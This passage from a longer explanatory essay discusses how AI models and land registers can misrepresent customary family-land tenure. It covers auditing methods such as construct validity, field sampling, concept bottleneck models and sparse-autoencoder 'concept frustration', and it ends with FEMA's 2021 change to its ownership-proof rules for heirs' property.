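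The models may also put more weight on public recognition than people do. When a story said that others regarded a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder about 16 more points than in a similar story without this detail, while people gave about 4 fewer. If this carries over to land, a model might favour the cousin whose name is on the title. But the stories differed in other ways, none involved a land register, and the participants all came from one country.

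A model's default point of view also matters. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe 3,000 street scenes, first without a specified point of view and then from the point of view of each of seven world regions. The default descriptions were about 23% closer in meaning to the European and North American versions than to the average of the others. The versions for Latin America and the Caribbean and for Oceania were furthest from the default.

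The models wrote both sets of descriptions, so this compares their default with their version of a Caribbean viewpoint, which real Caribbean people might not share. For Britain, Zhao and colleagues also had descriptions written by people. Asking the models for a British viewpoint made their descriptions slightly closer to these but did not reproduce their variety. A model told to answer as a Saint Lucian farmer might therefore mention family land but leave out that farmers in Morne Panache disagreed about the rules.

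A small example of the default view of land comes from *What are "Tangled Titles" & why it is important to address them*, in which the deeds office of Kent County, Delaware, quotes an answer from Google's AI. The answer describes a tangled title as unclear or disputed ownership, often because of incomplete paperwork or multiple heirs, and the remedies it lists are mostly legal, such as probate. This summarizes American usage reasonably well. NCLC's *Heirs Property Keeping it in the Family* (2024), a report about families losing their houses, likewise describes heirs with ever smaller fractions of a home. But the same answer would be misleading in Jamaica, where having many heirs is the purpose of family land. One quotation cannot show whether the model would give that answer about Jamaican family land.

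### Choosing the right word and producing it

Even a model that has learned about a custom may fail to mention it. Kinship words offer a way to test this, because many languages have separate words for relatives who share one word in English. In Hindi, for example, a father's elder brother is *tau* and his younger brother is *chacha*, but both are "uncle" in English.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, asked five openly available models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to particular relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The instructions stated the relationship exactly, so the model did not have to guess which uncle was meant. A program then checked whether the message contained an accepted word for that relative. Two of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about the same relationships, with four options each:

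| Model | Chose the right word | Produced an accepted word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.67% | 36.00% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.92% | 24.24% |

Lucky guesses explain little of the gap. To score 90.67%, GPT-OSS-120B would need to answer about 88% of the questions correctly without guessing, if its guesses on the rest had a one-in-four chance of being right. But it could also have ruled out wrong options without identifying the right one, because the options were not chosen to be especially close relatives.

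Writing a message also requires more than knowing a word. Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean script, so all of them failed, even if the model had learned the right words. GPT-OSS-120B's failed messages, however, were all in the right script. In Hindi, GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with relatives on the mother's side than with the matching relatives on the father's side. For example, it used the word for a father's mother in a message to a mother's mother. The checking program could also reject a valid regional word missing from its list.

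Pardasani and Singh therefore call the result an "evaluation-format gap" and do not claim that the models knew the words and failed to use them. The result is weaker evidence than Christiano and colleagues would need to show that a model represents something it does not report, but it does show that a multiple-choice score can be a poor guide to what a model will write. The problem also varies by model, and GLM-5.1 produced an accepted word 72% of the time. The study did not include the leading closed models.

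The tendency to favour the father's side would be a serious fault in a model that listed heirs to family land, which passes through both women and men. In Hindi, GPT-OSS-120B was 90 percentage points better on the father's side, but GLM-5.1 was only about 3 points better. The models as a group showed little difference in Korean. A developer could not assume that either result would hold for Jamaican families.

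The format of the question could matter just as much for land. A multiple-choice question about who may build on a parcel might include "any descendant of the first holder" among its answers. A relief official is more likely to type "Who owns this parcel?" and attach the register entry, which names a woman who has died. A model that picks the correct answer on the test could still produce a reply instructing the official to get the dead woman's signature.

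## How a mismatch can be found before deployment

A model can reproduce a land register's mistakes, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the register to find them. It makes sense to check the labels first, then visit a sample of parcels, and look inside the model last, because the later checks use what the earlier ones find.

### Auditing the labels

A relief agency cannot directly observe whose consent it needs for a new house, so it infers this from the type of holding in the register. Social scientists call something that must be inferred in this way a construct, and the way it is measured an operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between the two.

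A basic test is reliability, which means that the same case gets the same measurement twice. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system failed this test. According to Jacobs and Wallach, it counted a claimant's earnings over a month that began with the claim, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. A land agency could test reliability by giving one family's file to two registrars. But if both follow the same office rule and write "tenants in common", the test will not reveal that the label is wrong.

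Construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture, is harder to test. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. For the recorded type of holding, an auditor could ask:

| Aspect | Question about the recorded type of holding |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the entries look plausible to someone who knows the district? |
| Content validity | Does the field cover what decides whose consent is needed, and nothing else? |
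| Convergent validity | Do the entries agree with a well-tested measure, such as careful interviews? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they partly measure something else, such as who could afford a lawyer? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict events that nobody used to make them, such as who objects when a cousin builds? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already have good reason to believe about these families? |
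| Consequential validity | What happens to families if the agency relies on the entries? |

The field has poor content validity because it leaves out who lives on the land and whom the family listens to. It may also partly measure a family's contact with lawyers and courts, which would give it poor discriminant validity.

When a construct has several reasonable meanings, Jacobs and Wallach advise researchers to state which one they are measuring. "Owner" has several, so a developer who labels a column "owner" and trains a model to predict it without specifying a meaning is making an unstated decision about values.

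Agreement with a second measure is useful only if that measure is independent. A tax roll that clerks copied from the register will agree with the register. Jacobs and Wallach warn of the same "false sense of security" in criminal justice, where two risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree.

In *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, Weon and Kang (2026) measured how misleading it can be to check a score against a label taken from the same text. The score was meant to detect when one language model refuses a request and another does not. They calculated it from the first 50 characters of each reply and compared it with a keyword check on the same 50 characters. The AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.985 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Against a judgment of the complete replies,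 it fell to 0.592. The score and the keyword check had both responded to the models' stock opening phrases.

People can disagree about what counts as a refusal, so Weon and Kang rely more on a second experiment, which used correct and incorrect answers to questions. In that experiment, the AUC against the proxy was 0.184 higher than the AUC against correctness when the score and the proxy used the first 50 characters, and at most 0.045 higher from 120 characters onwards. They recommend repeating the proxy check on text that the score did not use. For land, this could mean ignoring the owner field and looking for signs of family land in burial records or witness statements. The repeated check will still miss an error that has spread to every document, for example if the surveyor, the tax clerk and the lawyer all copied the same name.

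### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, turn questions like these into a procedure called the Construct Validity Protocol. They designed it for measures that a computer derives from text, so it would suit a developer who uses a language model to find family land in deeds and interview notes. The developer would work through three phases:

1. Define family land and list its parts, such as who inherits and who may sell. List whatever else might influence the label, such as the district or the length of the document. Then collect clear examples, clear counterexamples and borderline cases, and ask experts whether the labels look right and what seems to drive them.
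2. Design the labelling to reduce those other influences. The developer could give the language model only the passages about inheritance and use, with names hidden. Another option is to score each document, score a rewritten version with the family's claims removed, and subtract the second score from the first.
3. Report five tests. Does the label survive small changes to the prompt or the model? Does it agree with an independent measure? Does it add anything beyond district, length and style? Does it separate the clear examples from the counterexamples? Does it predict later events that it ought to predict, and fail to predict ones that it should not?

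Li and colleagues tried the first and third tests on short comments that people had labelled by emotion. They scored each comment for gratitude in eight slightly different ways, and the scores agreed well. But a summary of the comments' vocabulary could account for about 78% of the variation in the score. Adding the score to a model that already used vocabulary, length and style still raised its AUC from 0.966 to 0.983.

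The 78% is hard to interpret because people express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so the score should partly measure vocabulary. An auditor would have the same difficulty with districts. Family land was much more common in Choiseul than in Saint Lucia as a whole, so a good label should vary somewhat by district.

Such tests are still uncommon. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that measured social concepts from text. Eleven rigorously tested reliability, but only one rigorously tested whether its results agreed with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out other influences. Li and colleagues have not yet run their full protocol on a new dataset, so the resources it requires and its failure rate are unknown. For land, the protocol's weak point is collecting examples in the first phase, because experts can supply only the forms of tenure they have heard of.

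### When labels agree and when labellers disagree

When a developer has a language model label the same documents several times, getting the same answers each time does not show that they are right. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) explain why in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*. They used 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on AI. Each respondent had written a free text and answered survey questions about safety, rights and whether AI systems can be explained. A language model rated every text five times on the same three subjects.

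The five sets of ratings were almost identical, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their correlations with the survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. Even at the highest correlation, the ratings could account for about 3% of the variation in the answers.

Differences in wording caused part of the gap. The model had to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. An organisation can discuss a risk at length without worrying about it much. The gap also depended on who was writing. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, since its wording and format also affect the answers. They show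 that the two measures differ, which repeating only one of them would not have revealed.

The same mistake is easy to make with land. The question "Does this document mention family land?" tests only whether the term appears. A lawyer may use the term to deny that a plot is family land, and a family that has held land this way for generations may never have written it down.

Disagreement between labellers can be more informative. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a labeller's tendency to give the correct label as a sum, which a standard formula then converts into a probability:

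*Y* = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the true label, β the difficulty of the case, ρ the labeller's lasting habits, and σ passing influences such as tiredness. When several answers are defensible, μ + δ replaces μ, where δ is the labeller's own settled view of the case.

To estimate these parts, a developer needs several people to label the same cases, give reasons, and later judge one another's answers without knowing who wrote them. If everyone struggles with the same cases, better files or clearer instructions may help. If some people consistently accept each other's answers and reject everyone else's, they may have a different idea of the right answer from the others.

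Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four people had decided whether one sentence followed from the other. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled answers. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, and 0.23 between particular pairs of labeller and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflected people's stable views more than mistakes about a single truth. This conclusion is tentative, because there were only four people and the difficulty of the items mattered almost as much as the strictness of the judges. The researchers also point out that two people may agree simply because they learned from the same guidelines.

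For land, an auditor could ask two clerks, two researchers and two family members to label the same 50 files. If the clerks accept each other's label of "tenants in common" but the family members reject it, the disagreement probably reflects an ontology mismatch. Six clerks might agree on every file, and the statistical model would then output their shared error as the correct label, so the choice of labellers matters more than the choice of statistics.

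### Comparing a sample of records with the field

Label audits mostly test categories that somebody has already thought of. To find other forms of tenure, somebody has to visit the land. The number of visits depends on how rare a form the auditor wants to find. If a form covers a share *p* of parcels, a randomly chosen parcel misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* parcels all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one case:

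*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a form with a 2% share, *n* is 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 parcels.

| Share of parcels | Parcels to visit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is practical for most forms of any importance. The pilots in Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent reached about as many households with small teams. But 149 visits would find only about three cases of a form with a 2% share, enough to show that it exists but too few to learn its rules or estimate how common it is. If there are five such forms, the chance of missing at least one could be nearly 25%. Visiting 228 parcels would reduce that chance to below 5%.

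The formula works only if the auditor recognises every case. If half the families with an unusual arrangement do not mention it, a 2% share is in effect a 1% share, and the auditor needs 299 parcels. Families in the pilots were wary of officials, so it also matters who visits them.

The formula also works only if the auditor chooses each parcel independently. To save on travel, a team might instead pick ten villages and visit 15 parcels in each. Suppose there are 50 villages of equal size, and a form exists in only one of them, where every family follows it. The form covers 2% of parcels, but ten randomly chosen villages have only a 20% chance of including that village. Spreading the same number of visits over more villages raises the chance of finding the form, but it also increases travel costs.

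A sample drawn from the register will leave out unregistered land. Picking random points on a map avoids this but favours large plots. Family parcels in Lalloo's Tobago survey were about 13 times as large as most private plots, so a random point is about 13 times as likely to fall on a given family parcel as on one of those plots. That helps an auditor who wants to find family land. To estimate what share of parcels are family land, the auditor has to weight each sampled parcel by 1 divided by its area.

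At each parcel, the interviewer should ask open questions before offering any closed list. An interviewer who begins with "Are you the owner, a tenant or a squatter?" will get one of those three answers and will show the respondent what sort of answer is expected. If three of the 149 families follow an unusual rule and each chooses the nearest word on the list, the auditor will miss the rule.

It is better to start with questions about actual events, such as "Who built the newest house here, and whom did they ask?", "What happened to the land when your grandmother died?", "Who picks the fruit?" and "Has anyone ever been refused?" After writing down the answers, the interviewer can show the respondent the register's categories and ask which comes closest and what it leaves out. This order gives the auditor two descriptions of the same parcel, one in the family's terms and one in the register's,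 so any mismatch is easy to see.

Residents may describe a family's rules differently from how relatives abroad do, so the auditor should also call someone who has moved away. Fieldwork can still miss rules that apply only in rare circumstances. For example, a family that has never had an offer for its land may not know whether every member would have to agree to a sale.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

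Some models are built so that an auditor can inspect how they reach their outputs. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-named concepts, then uses only those predictions to produce its output. A model for skin cancer might first predict whether an image shows dots or streaks, then estimate the chance of melanoma from those predictions. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported streaks can correct the error and get a new estimate. For land, the concepts might include "sole registered owner", "several houses" and "may sell".

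*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that some software built on language models has the structure of a concept bottleneck model. The language model answers a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. A relief agency would have built such a model if it had a language model fill in a form for each parcel and then applied a rule about consent.

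The outcome then depends on the list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of two types of fictional robot. Whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat helped determine its type, and there were five kinds of pointed foot and five kinds of flat foot. The training pictures showed only six of these ten kinds, so a list drawn from them had six separate foot concepts and none for the other four kinds.

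In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the unfamiliar kinds of foot. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list had a single concept for pointed or flat feet, the figures were 91% and 93%. Correcting the model's answers could not help where the list had no concept to correct, and a list of tenure forms drawn up in a few villages would have the same weakness. Broad concepts like "pointed or flat" may partly remedy this. For example, the question "Can an absent relative return and build?" may cover forms that the fieldworkers never met.

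More complicated designs let some information from the picture bypass the list, but none of the three that Skirzyński and colleagues tried outperformed an ordinary neural network in this test, even after perfect corrections. One of them did contain the missing information, since a simple classifier trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet could identify their foot shape from the model's internal numbers with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained only on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. An auditor may similarly need confirmed examples of family land to find it inside a model, which is another reason to do the fieldwork first.

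### How concept frustration works

An auditor with no such examples can try to detect a missing concept from the contradictions it causes. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to do this. Its example is a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The navigator expects that getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other, but someone who descends towards the centre of a round Earth gets closer to both. To a navigator with no concept of depth, the two distances seem to contradict each other.

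To look for hidden concepts like depth, Parisini and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the model's list of internal numbers for one parcel, each *d* is a direction, and most of the *z* values are zero. The autoencoder learns the directions without labels as it is trained to reproduce *x* from as few of them as possible. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a concept. A concept bottleneck model trained on the same internal numbers provides a direction for each human-named concept, so researchers can compare the two sets of directions.

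The comparison gives more weight to differences that affect the prediction. It takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to predict the outcome from the internal numbers.
2. Keep the examples about which this model is unsure, with a predicted probability *p* between 20% and 80%.
3. For each of these, work out how much the prediction would change if each internal number changed slightly. Call the resulting list *g*. Average *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over the examples to get a table of weights, *F*.
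4. Calculate the similarity between a named concept *q* and a hidden direction *d*:

*q*ᵀ*Fd* / √(*q*ᵀ*Fq* × *d*ᵀ*Fd*)

The result lies between −1 and +1. Comparing two named concepts works the same way.

The weights can reverse a comparison. Suppose a model has two internal numbers, one for how many relatives claim a parcel and one for the quality of the scanned deed. A named concept has the direction (1, 3) and a hidden one has (1, −3). Without weights, their similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look like opposites. If *F* gives the relatives a weight of 1 and the scan a weight of 0.01, the similarity becomes (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about +0.83, so the two directions mean nearly the same thing for this prediction.

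Two named concepts and a hidden direction are "frustrated" when their similarities have conflicting signs. For example, if the two concepts are positively related, there is a conflict when the hidden direction is similar to one and opposed to the other. The pair's score is the product of the two concepts' similarities with the hidden direction, ignoring the minus sign. If there are many hidden directions, the method uses the largest conflicting product. The overall score is the average over all pairs of named concepts.

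Suppose the relief agency's bottleneck model uses "sole registered owner" and "may sell", and their similarity is +0.1. The autoencoder finds a direction that is active on parcels where relatives elsewhere have a claim. Its similarity is +0.6 with "sole registered owner", perhaps because many such parcels are still in one ancestor's name, and −0.7 with "may sell". The product is:

0.6 × (−0.7) = −0.42

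The product is negative and +0.1 is positive, so the signs conflict and the score is 0.42. Roughly, kin claims are associated with having one name on the title and with not being free to sell, but the model associates one name on the title with being free to sell. A concept for kin claims would help the model distinguish a real sole owner from an ancestor whose name stands for 27 people.

A score of 0.42 is high for a single pair. All three similarities come from the same set of weights, so a conflict is possible only if the squares of the two hidden similarities add up to less than 1. That limit keeps their product below 0.5. Here the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85.

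### How well the method has worked

Parisini and colleagues first simulated the navigator's problem 50 times on a flat Earth and 50 times on a round one. The average score was 0.126 on the flat Earth and 0.198 on the round one. A version without the task weights did not distinguish between the two.

They then generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the hidden concepts related to the named ones. The bottleneck model's average accuracy was 69.9% when the hidden concepts contradicted the relations between the named ones, 71.8% when they were consistent with them, and 78.3% when they were unrelated. An ordinary model with no bottleneck was about 94% accurate in all three cases, so the contradictions had not made the task harder. The average frustration scores, in the same order, were 0.037, 0.028 and 0.016.

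For each of two tasks on real data, Parisini and colleagues chose three concepts whose relations conflicted. They trained one bottleneck model with the third concept hidden and another with all three. The language task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with the strength of the sentiment as the hidden concept. The vision task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the hidden concept.

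| Task | Score without the third concept | Score with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic headlines | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

The scores moved in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. Both score differences barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.049), and the accuracy gains did not reach it. The researchers also knew in advance which concept was missing. They showed that omitting it affected the scores, which is easier than finding a missing concept that nobody has thought of.

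### False alarms and hidden concepts the method would miss

On the simulated flat Earth, depth had no effect on the two distances, but the score was 0.126. The method searches many hidden directions for the largest conflict (60 in that experiment and 300 for the headlines), so it can find some conflict by chance. A score above zero is therefore not enough to show a hidden concept. An auditor could get a baseline for comparison by running the method on simulated data without one.

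The sign of a similarity can also be unstable. If the similarity between "sole registered owner" and "may sell" were −0.1 instead of +0.1, the score for the kin-claim direction would fall from 0.42 to zero. A small change in the training data might cause this. Retraining the model several times would show whether the sign stays the same.

The autoencoder may be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and tested four leading types of autoencoder on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which looks respectable, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Nearly all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

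This makes an unusual form of tenure harder for an auditor to find. The most common features in the test appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. If three of the four types of autoencoder had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, they would have stopped at features present in about 3% of samples. A tenure form with a 2% share would have fallen just below that cutoff. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. By the same rough calculation, it would have reached forms found on one parcel in 1,100. The choice of autoencoder could therefore determine whether the auditor finds an unusual form.

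Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real language models with parts of the autoencoders fixed at random values or kept close to them. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how easily their directions could be interpreted, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. A direction that seems to mean "kin claims" is therefore weak evidence that the model uses such a concept. An auditor could apply the same naming procedure to a partly random autoencoder and check whether it also yields a direction labeled "kin claims".

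Even with a good autoencoder, the frustration score detects only hidden concepts that cause a contradiction. In the artificial datasets, unrelated hidden concepts produced the lowest scores, yet the bottleneck model that left them out was still about 15 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. This gap is a simpler warning sign, and an auditor should check it first. The overall score can also understate a serious conflict because it is an average over all pairs of named concepts. With four concepts there are six pairs, so if one pair scores 0.42 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.07.

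A hidden concept gets no weight if it affects none of the measured tasks. If the model's task is to predict the recorded type of holding, a cousin's right to be buried on the land will probably not affect the answer, however clearly the model represents that right. The auditor would have to add a task that depends on the right, such as predicting where the family will allow someone to build. The fieldwork can supply both the idea for the task and the labels.

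The method also misses the model's most confident mistakes. The weight *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, and Parisini and colleagues leave out every example outside the 20–80% range. If the register listed many family parcels under one relative's name, and a model had learned to classify such parcels as "sole owner" with 99% confidence, they would contribute nothing to the comparison. Training the ordinary model on labels from the field sample could make it less sure about these parcels and bring them back into range. But nothing will help if the model's inputs are identical for family land and other land.

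### Who can name what is found?

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered directions whose meanings somebody has to work out. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes an automatic way of doing this for images. For each direction, the system collects the images on which it is most active and uses a language model that can read images to summarise what they have in common. Language models then score these proposed concepts, and the system drops the low scorers. To score well, a concept must be visible, help to distinguish the classes, and not describe the background.

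These rules make sense for photographs of birds, but they could remove what an auditor of land records is looking for. The system might reject a cairn at the edge of a plot as background, and it would reject a right to return because no photograph shows it.

The robot experiment gives another reason for caution. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model and a simulated expert correct the bottleneck model's concepts. Each was right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A language model could similarly be right about freehold and leasehold, guess about family land, and still have good average accuracy.

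People who live in the district are better able to name a direction, and an auditor can test whether they recognise it. The auditor shows a resident ten parcels, five on which the direction is very active and five on which it is not, and asks which five belong together. Someone who is guessing has a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five. A resident who picks correctly can then explain what those five have in common.

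An engineer might have called the direction "several small houses", but a neighbour might say that these are the plots where people come home to build, or where relatives are not speaking to each other. The auditor should ask more than one person, including someone who has moved away, because one cousin may call a plot "family land" while another calls it "my uncle's place".

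## What can be corrected, and who should decide?

An auditor who finds family land behind entries marked "sole owner" still has to decide what to change. There are at least six options:

| Repair | What changes | Fault it suits | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update values | Entries in the register | Out-of-date value | The choice of categories |
| Relabel | The answers a model learns from | Forced value | Predictions for parcels with identical inputs |
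| Add a class or relation | The schema | Forced value (new class) or missing field (new relation) | Every entry that nobody revisits |
| Retrain the representations | How the model groups its inputs | Forced value, if the inputs show the difference | The register |
| Abstain and refer | Who gives the answer | Any, if something triggers the referral | The model and the register |
| Change the decision rule | What an agency does with the answer | Any, for one kind of decision | The answer itself, for other users |

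Updating a value can turn one fault into another. When the clerk in the invented example replaces the dead woman's name with the names of 27 living people, the record is no longer out of date, but it now contains 27 forced shares.

The list of classes has to include family land before a developer can relabel a parcel as family land. Adding a relation, such as a right to return, takes more work than adding a class because somebody has to ask each family who has the right and what it covers.

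Abstaining and changing the decision rule leave the model as it is. Suppose a relief agency wants to know whether a resident may accept a new house on the family's behalf, and the model gives a probability *p* that she may. The agency decides that wrongly refusing a house does four units of harm, wrongly building one does one unit, and sending someone to ask costs half a unit. The expected costs are:

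- refuse: 4*p*
- build: 1 − *p*
- ask: 0.5

Asking is the best option when *p* is between 12.5% and 50%. If the agency has nobody to send, it should build whenever *p* is above 20%. An agency using a 50% cutoff could lower it to 20% in an afternoon.

But this works only if the model's confidence is low when it should be. A model trained on 100 identical "sole owner" entries would give that answer with full confidence every time, even if 40 of the parcels are family land, so it would never refer a case. The agency needs a trigger that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as the number of houses on a parcel. In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 family parcels had three or more houses, as did 6 of the other 60. If the agency sent someone to those 36 parcels and accepted "sole owner" for the rest, it would get 90 of the 100 right, assuming the visitors made no mistakes, compared with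 60 without visits.

### Reorganising a vision model's concepts

Retraining a model's representations is the most ambitious repair in the table. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried it on vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures it treats as alike. One model placed lizards near some plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. The researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, wanted the models to group things more as people do.

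The study used a test from cognitive science in which a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature* that November, gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat.

Cognitive scientists had already collected millions of these choices in a dataset called THINGS. But it uses only a few thousand images, and large models trained on it directly fit those images too closely and forget other skills. The researchers got round this in three steps:

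1. They froze a large vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it until its similarities matched the human choices. This was the teacher.
2. They sorted about a million other images into groups using the teacher, drew sets of three from the groups, and recorded how likely the teacher was to pick each image.
3. They trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's answers.

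On THINGS, the teacher agreed with people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people disagree so much that the researchers put the ceiling at 66.7%. They then tested the students on a new set of human judgments:

| What the pictures had in common | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little: broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
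| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | up to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad categories, where the worst student had done barely better than guessing. Students could match the correct answers more often than people agreed with each other, because the correct answer was whatever the majority had chosen, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

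The retrained models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Retraining also made the models better at learning a category from one labelled picture in 32 of 40 tests. That could help an auditor whose 149 field visits had turned up only three examples of an unusual form of tenure.

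This is strong evidence that developers can change a model's groupings. Whether the new groupings are right depends on who judged, and here the standard was the pooled choice of people looking at photographs. Suppose the pictures are aerial views of a family plot with three houses, a landlord's yard with three rented houses, and a family plot with one house. A stranger would probably pick the single house as the odd one out, while a villager who knew the families would pick the landlord's yard. If the judges are 90 strangers and 10 villagers, the teacher model learns to pick the single house about 90% of the time, but it doesn't learn that the villagers know something the strangers don't.

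A developer could use only villagers as judges, but that would not help with parcels that look identical from above. Graves might help distinguish some plots, but written interview notes would help more. The method may also work on text, since Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have similar problems with broad categories.

Having too few judgments could be another obstacle. If 400 adults in a village the size of Martha Brae each made 100 judgments, the developer would have 40,000, compared with the millions in THINGS. That might be enough to train a small adapter, but the adapter would learn only which parcels villagers consider alike. Two plots can be alike in every respect that villagers mention and still have different people entitled to build on them.

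### FEMA changes its rule

In 2021 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for temporary housing and basic home repairs after disasters in the United States, changed a decision rule without changing any land records. The people affected included owners of heirs' property, who often have no title in their own names.

FEMA has to verify that applicants own or occupy a damaged home, but it could choose what to accept as proof. For years it asked most homeowners for documents such as a deed, an insurance bill, a property tax receipt or a will. Dreier and Tran (2021) reported in *Why FEMA is denying disaster aid to Black families* that no law required such strict proof. FEMA had introduced it to stop fraud, which accounted for as much as 1% of aid each year.

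The rule shut out many people. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 20,000 owners of heirs' property failed to get federal help. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, FEMA turned down more than 80,000 applications from Puerto Rico over title problems. Dreier and Tran reviewed more than 9.5 million applications made since 2010 and found that FEMA refused about 2% of applicants because of title. The rate was twice as high in majority-Black counties, and it reached 35% in Hale County, Alabama, after tornadoes in March 2021.

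One man there, who was almost 90, had lived in the same house all his life. The title was in his grandfather's name, and he paid the taxes in the name of a brother who had died. FEMA rejected him twice. Rain was coming through another resident's roof when a lawyer told him to collect notarised signatures from all 15 heirs to his family's land, who lived as far apart as Las Vegas and Boston.

FEMA had let people on islands and tribal lands declare their own ownership since 2018. In September 2021, it extended this to heirs' property elsewhere. It also began accepting letters from public officials and receipts for major repairs, and trained inspectors to check documents at the damaged home. The change applied to that summer's Tennessee floods, a California wildfire and all later disasters, so its terms excluded the March tornadoes in Alabama.

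An heir may use a written declaration only as a last resort. According to *Documentation to Verify Ownership*, a chart of FEMA's requirements, it must include:

- the address and how long the applicant had lived there
- an account of the applicant's efforts to find ordinary documents, and why they failed
- the name of the relative who died and the date of death
- a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the applicant is the nearest relative in the line of succession
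- the applicant's name and signature

FEMA also asks for a copy of the death certificate. It does not accept declarations from squatters or declarations that other documents contradict. If several people claim the same house, someone with ordinary documents can qualify ahead of those who have only declarations. If all of them rely on declarations, FEMA pays the first to meet every requirement.

This rule would help a resident of the invented parcel, but the form would still misdescribe her family. She would have to swear that "my ownership includes all the rights and obligations of the deceased", when 26 cousins are as closely related to the first holder as she is. Her statement is another forced value, although it may do less harm than the old one because it decides who gets a repair grant, not who owns the land. It could do more harm later if a developer used FEMA's approved claims as labels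 for "owner", because the model would be trained partly on which cousin applied first.

### What the new rule achieved

In June 2022 FEMA's head, Deanne Criswell, told Congress that accepting a wider choice of documents had allowed 42,000 homeowners and more than 53,000 renters to get help that FEMA would have denied them a year earlier. NLIHC's *FEMA Program Assistance Reforms Support Nearly 100,000 Additional Disaster Survivors* (2022) puts the value of that help at about $350 million. FEMA's *More than 100,000 Additional Applicants Received Assistance as Renters and Homeowners* reports that the total had passed $559 million by December. That included more than $140 million for 11,600 people after Hurricane Ian, or about $12,000 each, and $44.7 million for more than 20,000 people after Hurricane Fiona, or about $2,200 each.

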